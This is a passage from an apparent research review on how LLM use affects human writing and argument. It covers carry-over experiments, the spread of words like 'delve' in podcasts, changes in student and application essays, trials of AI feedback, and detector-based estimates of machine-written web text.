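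People who had seen strategies now came up with ideas that were less original, and more alike as a group, than those of people who had always worked alone. The researchers found no such lasting effect for people who had seen ready-made ideas. This makes sense because a strategy for finding uses for a tire also applies to a bottle, while a specific use for a tire doesn't help. People had also resisted the ready-made ideas, submitting nearly two fewer per round than the model had shown them.

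In the other experiment, 640 people worked on word puzzles that each had one right answer. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book", which goes with all three. People who had received guidance from the model on earlier puzzles later scored 10.6 percentage points lower when working alone than people who had received no help. Those who had received only answers did not differ clearly from either group.

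If essays work the same way, a chatbot that teaches every student one method of building an argument could make their later writing more alike than a chatbot that gives them reasons would. But Kumar and colleagues tested people only minutes after the help ended. The guidance also took longer to read than the answers, so fatigue may explain some of the later difference.

### The essay experiment with brain recordings

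In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. Only 18 of the 54 people returned for a fourth session, in which those from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and those from the no-tools group used ChatGPT. The experiment took four months.

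The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and calculated how closely the signals at different electrodes were related. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users had weaker connections in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower engagement. ChatGPT users had also struggled to quote from essays they had just written.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Comment on*, their critique of the experiment, that it needed about 159 participants. That figure assumes a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but the fourth session would be far too small even for the usual 80%. They add that weaker connections might reflect a different strategy or lower motivation instead of less thought.

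The bigger problem for studying habits is that the fourth session reused earlier essay questions. Someone who had already written about a question with ChatGPT could remember the earlier essay, and no group returned to a familiar question with the same tool as before. Stanković and colleagues also point out that *Your Brain on ChatGPT* does not report participants' answers to interview questions about their arguments. Those answers might have been better evidence of reasoning than the brain recordings. On the study's website, the researchers call their conclusions preliminary.

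### Losing a skill or gaining a habit

Larger experiments show that people can do worse on their own after using a model. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people about ten minutes of problems, with or without GPT-5, and then removed the model without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, people who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three problems, while the control group solved 77%. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the task closest to argument, GPT-5 users solved 76% and the control group solved 89%. The GPT-5 users also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group.

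In the fractions experiment, the drop was concentrated among the 61% of GPT-5 users who said they had mostly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the model, and the groups probably differed in some way that affected their scores, even though a short pretest had found no significant differences between them. Those who said they had not used the model at all solved 89%, well above the control group, which had also worked without AI.

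Some experiments find harm, but in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant did no worse on average immediately after losing it, and those with less education kept a modest part of their gains. The paper does not call this learning, because the follow-up did not test the same skills on a new task.

Researchers could easily mistake a loss of persistence for homogenization. People who give up sooner tend to stop at the first reasons that come to mind, which are probably the common ones. A group of such writers would argue more alike without having learned anything from the model. To show that a habit came from the model, researchers need to find the model's patterns in people's unaided work. So far, the best evidence of this kind concerns word choice.

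### ChatGPT's words in conversation

Unscripted speech largely avoids the composition effect, because speakers have to come up with a word like "delve" themselves, while writers can paste it into an essay as part of a model's text.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) to podcasts published up to April 2026. They collected 1.4 million episodes, about a million hours of audio, and used software to keep those with spontaneous speech and a real exchange between speakers, which left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. They also analyzed 360,445 academic talks, where speakers are more likely to use a script.

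To find the words ChatGPT favors, they had GPT models polish or rephrase texts that people had written. They then scored each word by

log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the share of edited texts containing the word and p₀ is the share of original texts containing it. If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 20% of the edited versions, its odds rise from 1 in 99 to 1 in 4, about 25-fold, for a score of 3.2. For "delve" in scientific abstracts edited by GPT-3.5, the odds rose about 380-fold.

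The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then served as a natural experiment. "Delve" might have become more common anyway, so the researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They took other words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do and weighted them so that their combined frequency tracked that of "delve" over the six years before the release. If the estimate is that 2.1% of episodes would contain "delve" and 3.0% do, its use is 43% higher than expected.

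In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after the release. When the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 of the comparison words, none departed from its prediction as sharply. The increase was 32% in education podcasts, which was not quite statistically significant, and 31% in business podcasts. There was no increase in sports podcasts.

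Other words changed along with "delve." Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly, and only 2 clearly declined. The researchers also repeated the analysis with each of 28 earlier dates in place of the release date and found no comparable rise. This makes it unlikely that these words were already spreading faster.

The conversations may still include some machine-written text. The software judged spontaneity from the middle of each episode, so it could miss an introduction that was written with ChatGPT and read aloud by the host, which can add "delve" to an otherwise unscripted conversation. The researchers could check this by leaving out the first few minutes of every episode.

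Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but less consistent change in 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Use of 20 AI-associated words rose moderately overall, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. But six of the 20, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common. "Align" had one of the clearest increases, which may be partly because these podcasts often discuss AI, where "alignment" is a technical term.

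### An experiment with mugs and cups

Podcasts can't show whether the speakers used ChatGPT or picked up its words from other people. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of nine word pairs, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose one word for the chatbot to use consistently. Participants also described the pictures aloud.

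After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because the word each person heard was chosen at random, tiredness or a loss of motivation can't explain why people who heard "mug" said "mug". Experiments on argument should use random assignment too. But the new pictures showed the same kinds of object, so the test is more like writing a new letter about the library than writing one about parking. Participants also believed they were describing the pictures for a future player of the game, and may have treated the chatbot's words as part of how the game works. The test came only a few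 minutes later, so it can't show how people will talk next month.

Switching from "cup" to "mug" is also easy because the two words mean the same thing, whereas a person who adopts a new reason may have to give up an old one or defend the new one against objections. Someone who says "let's delve into the budget" instead of "let's look at the budget" has not changed how she thinks about budgets. The speech studies are therefore strong evidence that LLMs have changed how people talk, but only at the level of wording, the shallowest of the four levels of argument.

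Researchers could also use the podcasts to compare how often speakers concede a point before disagreeing, or how often they support a claim with a particular case instead of a general principle. They would have to allow for changes in guests and topics, which affect how people argue much more than whether they say "meticulous".

### Avoiding the sound of a machine

The use of "delve" in podcasts fell after mid-2024. In a sample of all kinds of podcast, it ended up 35% below the level the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT, although the margin of error is wide (7% to 57% below). "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels.

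One possible reason is that people learned to associate "delve" with AI and began to avoid it. Another is that ChatGPT changed. GPT-4o favored the word much less than GPT-3.5 had, and GPT-5 uses it slightly less than people do when editing abstracts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that AI-favored words in scientific writing have come and gone as models developed.

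Less exposure could explain why "delve" returned to its old level, but it doesn't as easily explain why the word fell below that level. GPT-5's low use of "delve" is a weak explanation too, because people didn't generally stop saying the words that ChatGPT tends not to use. Deliberate avoidance is probably at least part of the reason. It would also explain a pattern that *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) notes in earlier studies, where the most notorious words declined after public attention while less conspicuous ones kept spreading.

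People can also change their behavior around AI for reasons other than imitation. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment in which people turned down unfair offers of money more often, at their own expense, when they thought their choices would train an AI. They kept doing this later, when no AI was involved.

In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva (2026) tested what happens when people try to sound human. Each participant in a chain edited a news article to make it read more like human writing and less like the output of a simulated LLM. The next participant received the edited version and was told that the LLM had since learned the previous person's tricks.

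People kept finding new ways to make the text seem human, but its vocabulary became steadily less varied. Sentence complexity did not change systematically, and errors increased only slightly, in the early rounds. So writers who try to avoid a model's style may not make public writing more varied, at least when they work alone. But repeated editing may simplify a text whatever the aim. Comparing these chains with others in which people only try to improve the article would help test this.

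Writers trying not to sound like a model could change their arguments as well as their words. One who thinks that opening with "While" and weighing both sides sounds like ChatGPT may stop conceding anything. If half of a group concedes more often after using a model and the other half less often, the average may not change. Researchers should therefore measure how much each writer changed, in either direction, and ask the writers which features of the model's writing they noticed.

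### An experiment on argument

An adequate experiment would combine the stages described at the start of this section with the random choice between "mug" and "cup". Everyone would write two short essays unaided. For the next eight weeks, they would write one essay a week, either alone or with one of two versions of the same model. One version would concede the main objection at the start and argue from particular cases, while the other would answer it at the end and argue from general principles. Everyone would write on new questions under supervision one week after the eight weeks ended, and again three months later.

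If writers from the two model groups later argue differently from each other, and each group's arguments resemble those of the model it used, the writers have picked up the models' patterns. A general loss of persistence wouldn't explain this difference, because it would affect both groups alike. Comparing both groups with the control group would show whether using a model had also made people's arguments more alike or worse.

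| Level | What to record in the unaided essays |
|---|---|
| Wording | How often the writer uses words and phrases that the model favored |
| Structure | Where the writer answers the main objection, and whether a proposal directly follows the first reason |
| Support | Whether each reason is a particular case or a general principle, and how many other writers give it |
| Main argument | The position, how firmly the writer holds it, and how many other writers share it |

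After each essay, the researchers could also test the warrant by asking whether the writer would keep their position if a key fact turned out to be false. Raters would score quality separately.

To estimate how many people this needs, we can start from de Rooij and Biskjaer's finding that AI made people's work more alike by about a third of a standard deviation while they were using it. Suppose half of that effect remains afterward, so that d = 0.167. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

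n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

people, where r is the correlation between a writer's baseline and final scores. If r is 0.5, n is about 420. If one person in five drops out, the researchers have to recruit about 530 per group, or 1,600 for all three. An experiment with 61 people would have only about one chance in ten of detecting an effect this small.

The formula is only approximate for similarity, because each writer's score depends on what the others wrote. For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether an essay concedes a point early, detecting a rise from 30% to 40% requires about 350 people per group, even without baseline scores.

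The hardest part may be finding a control group. More than a billion people now use AI, and many participants would use a chatbot for other writing during the eight weeks. If this shrank the effect to 60% of the expected size, the experiment would need nearly three times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. The researchers would at least have to record this outside use. They could also recruit people who rarely use chatbots, though those people may be the least likely to pick up a chatbot's habits.

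## Measuring change in student argument

The experiment described above would take more than a thousand volunteers and several months. An easier source of evidence is the archives universities already hold, which contain thousands of students' answers to the same question from before and after ChatGPT's release. Comparing these answers can show whether student writing has changed, but not how any one student reasons.

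### What an archive can show

Education suits this kind of measurement because the task changes little from year to year. Students of about the same age write essays of about the same length, and teachers mark them against the same criteria. Some courses also hold supervised exams, so researchers can compare supervised and unsupervised writing, which they can't do with newspapers.

Suppose a course asks every year whether the town library should open on Sundays, once as homework and once in a handwritten exam. In 2022, 20% of the essays in both sets open by conceding the other side's best point. In 2026, 45% of the homework essays and 25% of the exam essays do. The exam essays contain no text pasted from ChatGPT, so their 5-point rise reflects what students now do on their own, whether they learned it from a chatbot or a teacher. The homework essays rose by 25 points, and the other 20 probably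 come from help with the text.

Most archives have no exam to compare with, so other changes, such as a change in the task, are easy to mistake for the effect of AI. Hagemann (2026), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, compared applications to a US medical school from 2021–22 and 2023–24. One essay, about a time when the applicant was unsuccessful, was optional in the first period and required in the second, so the later essays include some by people who would have skipped the question when it was optional.

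The mix of applicants may also change. Many US colleges stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic, and in June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. If these changes brought in more applicants from groups that often write about family hardship, such essays would become more common without any group writing differently.

Hidden AI use is a problem even in experiments. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, told 328 people to write without AI, then judged from the style of the essays that 69 had probably used it. Nobody knows how accurate such judgments are, but researchers can't assume that people told to write without AI will do so. In an archive of homework, hidden use produces a composition effect, because a model partly wrote some of the later essays.

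### More varied words, less varied ideas

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. In four large comparisons, they measured the variety of words, of sentences within each essay, and of whole essays across applicants. As they had predicted, the words became more varied after the release and the ideas became less varied.

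Two invented passages show how the first two measures can diverge. One applicant writes, "The library was warm. My brother did his homework there. I learned to fix the printer." Another writes, "The library nurtured my curiosity. Its shelves ignited a hunger for discovery. Every volume kindled a passion for learning." The second applicant has the richer vocabulary, but her three sentences mean nearly the same thing. If we used semantic embeddings to measure the distance between each pair of sentences, the average might be 0.8 for the first passage and 0.2 for the second.

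The third measure can fall even if each essay covers varied topics. An essay that moves from a robotics club to a knee injury to a lesson about resilience is varied in itself, but if a thousand applicants all cover the same three topics, their essays are similar to one another. Moon and colleagues found that variety had fallen both within essays and between them.

A trend alone can't show that AI was responsible, so the researchers also ran three controlled experiments, some with applicants from the archive. Using AI produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas. The experiments suggested that this happens because varied words tend to go with varied ideas when people write unaided, while in LLM writing this association is weaker or even reversed.

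The direction of the trend is better established than its importance. If half of the applicants wrote before ChatGPT and half after, a sample this large could detect a difference of about 0.01 standard deviations, which no reader would notice. The trends were strongest among applicants from minoritized groups, and here the court ruling is a possible confound, because it still allowed colleges to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. If more applicants chose that subject, their essays would have become more alike even without AI. But this would not explain the experimental results, so AI probably caused at least part of the change.

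A personal statement is also only partly an argument. It uses events from the writer's life to support the claim that the college should admit the writer. Every applicant defends the same claim, and nobody has to answer an opponent. Less varied ideas could mean that applicants now choose similar events, or that they draw the same lesson from different ones. Only the second would closely resemble a change in reasoning.

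### Longer essays in an online course

In *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025) studied essays that were closer to argument. They collected 56,878 essays by 3,582 participants in a free course on the ethics of AI, run by the University of Helsinki and its partners. The course kept its essay questions the same, and the researchers compared essays written before ChatGPT's release with essays written at least a year after it.

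The average essay grew from about 150 tokens to 230, with a sharp jump around March 2023. "Delve" and "foster" each became more than ten times as common. The essays also became slightly easier to read. Their readability score rose from 12.7 to 15.3, though scores between 10 and 30 all indicate writing at the level of a college graduate.

Leppänen and colleagues also report less varied vocabulary, because the ratio of distinct words to all words fell from 0.617 to 0.577. As with the Reddit replies discussed earlier, this ratio falls as texts get longer. Going by the averages, a typical essay grew by about 80 words, and its number of distinct words rose from about 93 to about 133. That could easily happen if the same person wrote more. The result therefore doesn't contradict the more varied vocabulary in personal statements. Researchers could check whether length explains the drop by comparing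 only the first 100 words of each essay.

The researchers looked for changes in subject matter with topic models, which group words that tend to occur together and estimate how much of each group a text contains. They found no meaningful change on the two assignments that gave students the most freedom. But topic models can miss a complete reversal of the main argument, because an essay in favor of facial recognition in train stations uses much the same words as an essay against it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the students' arguments stayed the same.

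The use of some individual terms did change. Mentions of transparency more than quadrupled and mentions of accountability tripled, while deepfakes' share fell by almost three-quarters. Public debate about AI changed greatly in these years, so students may have raised the new concerns themselves. Public debate does not as easily explain why "recommendation system" became four times as common while "recommender system", which means the same thing, nearly disappeared. Many students may have taken the term from a model, but this is only a change in wording.

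### Which students use a model

If some groups of students use models more than others, their essays may change much more than the average essay does. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective US university between 2020 and 2024. They estimated how much of each essay came from an LLM by comparing its wording with essays from before ChatGPT and with essays they generated using GPT-4o.

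In the 2023–24 cycle, the average estimated share of LLM-written text was 10.2% for applicants whose application fee the university had waived because of financial need, and 8.0% for the others. About 40% of each group showed no sign of AI use, but heavy use was more common in the fee-waiver group, where 22.7% had an estimate above 13%, compared with 18.7% of the others. Perhaps applicants who couldn't afford an essay coach used a chatbot instead. The true averages are probably lower, because the method also attributed 3% to 5% of the text to LLMs in earlier years, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT.

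Hagemann found no clear link between AI use and socioeconomic status among medical school applicants. GPTZero, a commercial detector, rated 12.3% of the main personal statements from 2023–24 as more likely than not to involve AI, compared with 2.7% from before ChatGPT. The 2.7% are presumably almost all false alarms. Applicants in 2023–24 had to certify that their essays were not the product of AI, so some seem to have used it secretly despite an explicit ban. The two studies may disagree because their applicants differed, or because Hagemann judged status by parents' education and occupation rather than by financial need.

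Lee and colleagues also found that essays by richer and poorer applicants became more alike in average vocabulary and complexity. The gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT and narrowed faster afterward. Group averages can converge like this without homogenization. If two applicants in one group score 4 and 6 on some measure and two in the other score 8 and 10, the averages are 5 and 9. If the scores become 1 and 13 in the first group and 0 and 14 in the second, both averages are 7, but the four essays differ more than before.

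### What students ask for

Archives rarely record what a student asked the model to do. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* observed 77 college students, who each had about half an hour to write an argumentative essay on what people lose when machines replace them. The researchers supplied a version of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, which students could use however they liked, and recorded every message, keystroke and paste.

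In 137 of the 320 messages about the essay, students asked ChatGPT to write all of it or a substantial part, such as the conclusion. More than half of the students did this at least once, and 20 asked for a complete essay outright, usually by pasting in the question. Of the 77 students, 15 submitted essays that ChatGPT had written entirely.

Other requests affect an argument less visibly. Thirty-five students asked for help with planning. One had chosen a side and wanted reasons why automation is good for society, while another pasted the essay question and asked for the answer. Seven students copied text from the model's answers to planning questions into their essays. Thirty-four asked for a review of existing text, most often for proofreading, and only ten supplied an idea and asked the model to put it into words. These students evidently wanted ideas and finished text more than help expressing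 their own ideas.

The figures probably don't describe ordinary coursework very well. The researchers told students to write as if for a grade, but the only reward was a chance to win a $10 gift card, so they lost nothing by handing the work to the model. But the students also knew they were being recorded, which may have made them more careful. The researchers have published the messages and writing records, so others could trace each reason in an essay to the student or the model.

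### Does AI feedback teach argument?

*As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* (Liu and Shi, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 312 undergraduates wrote essays about whether universities should require a course in AI. A week later, each student received comments from a model, comments from a teacher or a general message, and then revised the essay. Compared with the general message, the model's comments improved the revised essays by 0.60 standard deviations, and the teacher's comments improved them by 0.59.

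Models can also help teachers give feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a trial with 354 students in which teaching assistants either wrote feedback alone or could use and edit a model's suggestions. Students revised better when the teaching assistants had access to the suggestions (d = 0.50).

Both trials measured revisions of an essay that had already received comments. If a teacher writes "add evidence that people need the computers", a student can raise her mark by adding it, without learning to notice missing evidence in her next essay. Measuring that learning, like measuring carry-over, requires having students answer a new question without AI.

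Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, ran such a test with 744 undergraduates in China. Over four weeks, each student wrote four reports with a research question, an argument and a conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four ways of working:

- The model wrote a draft, and the student evaluated and revised it.
- The student wrote a draft, the model commented, and the student revised.
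- The student wrote a draft, the model edited it, and the student accepted or rejected each change with a reason.
- The student worked without AI.

Everyone then wrote a report on a new topic without AI. On a scale from 0 to 24, students who had worked from the model's drafts averaged 16.0 and those who had judged its edits averaged 15.9. Students who had received four rounds of the model's comments averaged 14.6, the same as those who had never used AI.

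The researchers also gave everyone an AI-generated report containing 12 deliberate errors, such as circular arguments and evidence that contradicted the conclusion. Students who had worked from the model's drafts found 61% of the errors, while the other groups found 51% to 53%. Judging individual edits evidently improved students' writing without making them better at finding flaws in a whole argument.

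This is the best evidence here on unaided skill, but the final test came immediately after the fourth report, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Students could also have used another chatbot outside the course platform. The groups sat in the same classes and may have shared advice, which would tend to shrink the measured differences between them.

The timing of feedback may matter too. Wu, Mohd Kasim and Abd Razak (2026), in *From product scoring to online language processing*, randomly assigned 297 Chinese students of English to receive AI comments while they wrote, AI comments after a draft, or no individual feedback. For students in the first group, software triggered a comment when, for example, they kept deleting text, and the model was told to ask a question rather than supply wording. Two weeks later, on a new argumentative essay written without AI, students who received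 comments while writing scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who received them after drafting. Because both groups received AI feedback, this difference does not show whether AI feedback is better than no individual feedback.

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a model does the work instead of giving feedback. Their participants were 900 adults with an average age of about 25. Some had to submit a position and an outline before getting access to AI, then compare the model's points with their own. Others had to use the model's text with as few changes as possible, and the rest wrote alone. Within 20 minutes, everyone wrote another essay without AI, on either banning private cars from city centers or moving to a four-day working week.

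People who had adopted the model's text reasoned worse in the second essay than people who had written alone (d = −0.28), and their essays covered fewer perspectives (d = −0.23). Those who had started with an outline did no worse than people who had written alone. The result barely changed when the researchers put the 69 suspected AI users back into the comparison. But some of the gap may reflect a lack of recent practice rather than a loss of skill, because the people who had written alone had just composed an argument and those who had adopted the model's text had not.

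| Study | What the researchers compared | Test | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shi | AI feedback with no substantive feedback | Revision of the same essay | 0.60 |
| *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* | Feedback with AI suggestions with human-only feedback | Revision of the same essay | 0.50 |
| Fan and Chang | AI feedback with no AI | New report, unaided | 0.00 |
| Fan and Chang | Revising AI drafts with no AI | New report, unaided | 0.35 |
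| Fan and Chang | Judging AI edits with no AI | New report, unaided | 0.36 |
| Wu and colleagues | AI feedback during writing with AI feedback after drafting | New essay, unaided, two weeks later | 0.38 |
| Liu and colleagues | Adopting AI text with no AI | New essay, unaided, within 20 minutes | −0.28 |

The evidence on conversational tutoring and debate practice is thinner. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a randomized comparison of a general chatbot with one that identifies weaknesses in an argument and asks critical questions about them. Students revised while they talked to the chatbot and didn't write another essay afterward, so the study didn't measure what they learned to do alone. In *PolyDebate*, Yin, Kuan and colleagues (2026) built a game in which learners debate an AI opponent. They evaluated the opponent, the feedback and users' impressions, but not learners' later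 skill.

*Heterogeneous Debate Engine* (2026) tested students before and after they read a debate between models about whether to divert a runaway trolley. But it divided 22 students among four conditions, far too few to measure a difference in skill. The pilot is more useful as a warning, because one of the comparison systems wrongly used Kant's philosophy to defend pulling the lever and none of the students noticed.

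These trials mostly measured how good the arguments were, not how much they differed between students. A class could improve by 0.35 standard deviations while every student settled on the same three reasons. Researchers could easily check for this by counting shared reasons in the unaided essays they have already collected.

### What graders reward

Students tend to repeat whatever earns good marks. If graders give extra credit for an early concession and a balanced conclusion, more students will write that way, including some who never use a chatbot.

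Moon and colleagues found that raters judged essays written after ChatGPT more creative, although the essays' ideas were less varied. The greater variety of words explained the higher ratings. Both human and AI raters showed this pattern, even when they considered many essays together, so a teacher reading a whole pile might also miss the repetition. In *Argument Collapse*, general-purpose evaluators also preferred model essays. Creativity ratings are not grades for argument, but a teacher who takes rich wording as a sign of good thinking could make the same mistake.

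At the university Lee and colleagues studied, however, applicants with a higher estimated share of LLM text in their essays were less likely to be admitted. At an estimated share of 13%, the odds of admission were about 11% lower for applicants without a fee waiver and 22% lower for those with one, after allowing for grades, test scores and other records. Readers may have disliked these essays, or the applicants may have been weaker in ways the records didn't capture. Hagemann found no relation between detector scores and admission. Neither result suggests that sounding like a model helps an applicant. This may not apply to classroom arguments, because admissions readers are looking for an individual, while a teacher may be looking for a thesis, evidence and a reply to objections.

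Grading criteria can themselves make essays look more like a model's. The question about machines, from a US college entrance test, required students to relate their view to at least one other perspective, and Liu and colleagues' graders gave credit for handling counterarguments. A student who concedes a point in such an essay may just be following instructions. Researchers who compare the number of concessions before and after ChatGPT therefore need to check whether the criteria also changed.

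Automated grading could spread one set of preferences across many classrooms, particularly if teachers defer to it. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that teaching assistants in the trial agreed with 88% of the model's judgments on the grading criteria. But the software offered them those judgments as suggestions, so the figure may include deference as well as real agreement. Having them grade some essays before seeing the suggestions would separate the two.

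Comparing how different graders score a few essays isn't enough to establish which patterns they reward. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *Developing Critical Thinking in Second Language Learners*, had ChatGPT, the writing program Grammarly and an instructor grade essays, but there were only ten writers and each grader used different criteria. A better test would use two versions of each of 100 student essays, with the same position and equally strong support. One version would open with a concession and a general principle, the other with the claim and a particular case. Each grader, human or automated, would see one version of each essay, chosen at random. If the first version scored half a point higher on average, that difference would measure how much the graders reward the pattern itself.

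### Comparing assignment designs

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, asking students for their own outline before they used AI kept their unaided reasoning from falling, but the evidence that it improves reasoning is weak. The outline group scored 0.21 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who wrote alone, a difference that was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. About a fifth of the outline group never submitted an acceptable outline before using AI.

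The evidence is stronger for having students critique a model's argument, which improved both unaided writing and error detection in Fan and Chang's trial. *Positionings of GenAI in the feedback process*, a study of argumentative essays by 101 Chinese learners of English, also reports an advantage for students who gave feedback to a model. That study did not assign students at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

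However, when Fan and Chang measured how inclined students were to hand their judgment to AI, they detected no benefit from revising AI drafts among the roughly one-third most inclined to do so. Students who revised AI drafts used an average of 28% of their prompts to ask the model for a judgment they were supposed to make themselves, such as what was wrong with a paragraph, and this share was higher among students more inclined to delegate. The benefit of judging edits did not depend on this inclination, perhaps because students had to enter their reasons in a form that gave them no access to the model.

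Critique exercises also have every student start from a model's argument. If thirty students improve a draft that defends a trial period for Sunday opening, they may become better critics but still all hand in essays about a trial period. A teacher could reduce this risk by asking students to write an outline first and then criticize a model's case for the opposite side. That combination seems promising, but these trials tested its parts separately.

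None of the trials tested an oral defense, in which students answer questions about an essay they have submitted. Its main advantage is that a teacher can probe the warrant directly, for example by asking whether the library should still open on Sundays if no one used the computers. Researchers could test whether oral defense improves argument or only discourages copying by telling a random half of a class at the start of term to expect one, then comparing everyone's unaided essays at the end.

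## Estimating how much public text is machine-written

Researchers who study public writing usually can't ask the writers whether they used an LLM, so they run a detector on a large sample of texts. From the results, they estimate what share of the texts are machine-written, meaning that an LLM generated or substantially edited them.

They need this share to separate a composition effect from a change in how people write. In the earlier example of an opinion page, only 10% of the columns were machine-written, so a rise from 20% to 30% in columns opening with a direct claim meant that people had changed how they write. If 20% of the columns were machine-written, composition alone would raise the rate to 32%, so the same 30% would mean that people now open with a direct claim slightly less often than before.

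### Choosing what to count

The share of machine-written pages on the web can be measured among all pages online on a given date or only among those published that month. The first figure is lower because it includes decades of pages published before ChatGPT was released. Researchers also have to choose which languages to include, how long a page must be, and how much AI involvement makes a page machine-written. The last choice is hard because, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, people use AI for outlining, drafting, rewriting and editing.

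Next, researchers need a sample of pages. The Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 English-language pages drawn at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It samples heavily linked sites at a higher rate, because a simple random sample would contain few of their pages.

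Researchers who sample equal numbers of pages from large and small sites need to weight the results by each group's share of all pages. Suppose they check 1,000 pages from large sites, where 12% are machine-written, and 1,000 from small sites, where 28% are. The sample average is 20%. If small sites hold 70% of all pages, the weighted estimate is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 28%, or about 23%.

Common Crawl also misses pages that require a login and many behind a paywall. It therefore covers little social media and few columns from large newspapers, so researchers have to study those separately.

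### Correcting for a detector's errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written texts it correctly leaves unflagged. The texts it flags are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

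Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and has a specificity of 99%. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true share of machine-written pages is 0.09/0.79, or about 11%. If its sensitivity is 40%, the true share is 0.09/0.39, or about 23%. In the second case, a sample of 1,000 pages would contain about 231 machine-written pages. The detector would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag 8 human-written pages, for a total of 100 flags.

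The estimate depends just as much on specificity. At 95% specificity and 80% sensitivity, the estimated true share falls to 6.7%. At 90% specificity, it falls to zero, because false alarms would account for all the flags.

### Finding the error rates

Few people wrote webpages with language models before 2022, so nearly every older page that a detector flags is a false alarm. Visokay and colleagues used this to test Open Pangram, a freely available version of Pangram's detector. They had set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human-written texts in a standard test collection. On pages from 2019 to 2021, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, probably because page templates set off the detector. An estimate based on the test collection's 1% rate would have counted many of these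 pages as machine-written.

Researchers can't use older pages to measure how specificity has changed since those pages were written. If people have picked up words like "delve" from ChatGPT, as the podcast studies suggest, detectors may now be more likely to mistake their own writing for machine-written text. Researchers who assume specificity has stayed the same would then overestimate AI use, because they would count some human writing influenced by AI as machine-written.

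Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers need texts they know to be machine-written, and the result depends on which texts they use. Open Pangram detected 72% of fully generated English texts in one collection and 94% of texts that people had co-written with a model in another. In languages other than English, it detected only 36%. Visokay and colleagues also had to leave out texts similar to those the detector had trained on. Including them would have raised the detector's apparent sensitivity on generated English text from 73% to 90% and made the estimated AI share about a fifth too low.

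These error rates add more uncertainty than sampling does. If 10% of 10,000 sampled pages are flagged, the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. Visokay and colleagues accounted for both sampling error and uncertainty about the detectors, and estimated that 23.6% of pages were machine-written in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the statistical model is correct. The researchers let the detectors' accuracy change once, after 2021. When they assumed no change, the estimate rose to 27.7%, though this version fit the data much worse. When they let specificity drift gradually in a pilot, the estimate was between 9% and 22%. A rise in flags can mean either more machine-written text or more false alarms, and the data alone aren't enough to distinguish them. Binoculars, a second detector meant to help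 with this, did little better than chance on webpages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. The model also attributes about 2% of pages in December 2021 to AI, which is surely too many, since ChatGPT had not yet been released.

### Why the estimates range from 10% to 35%

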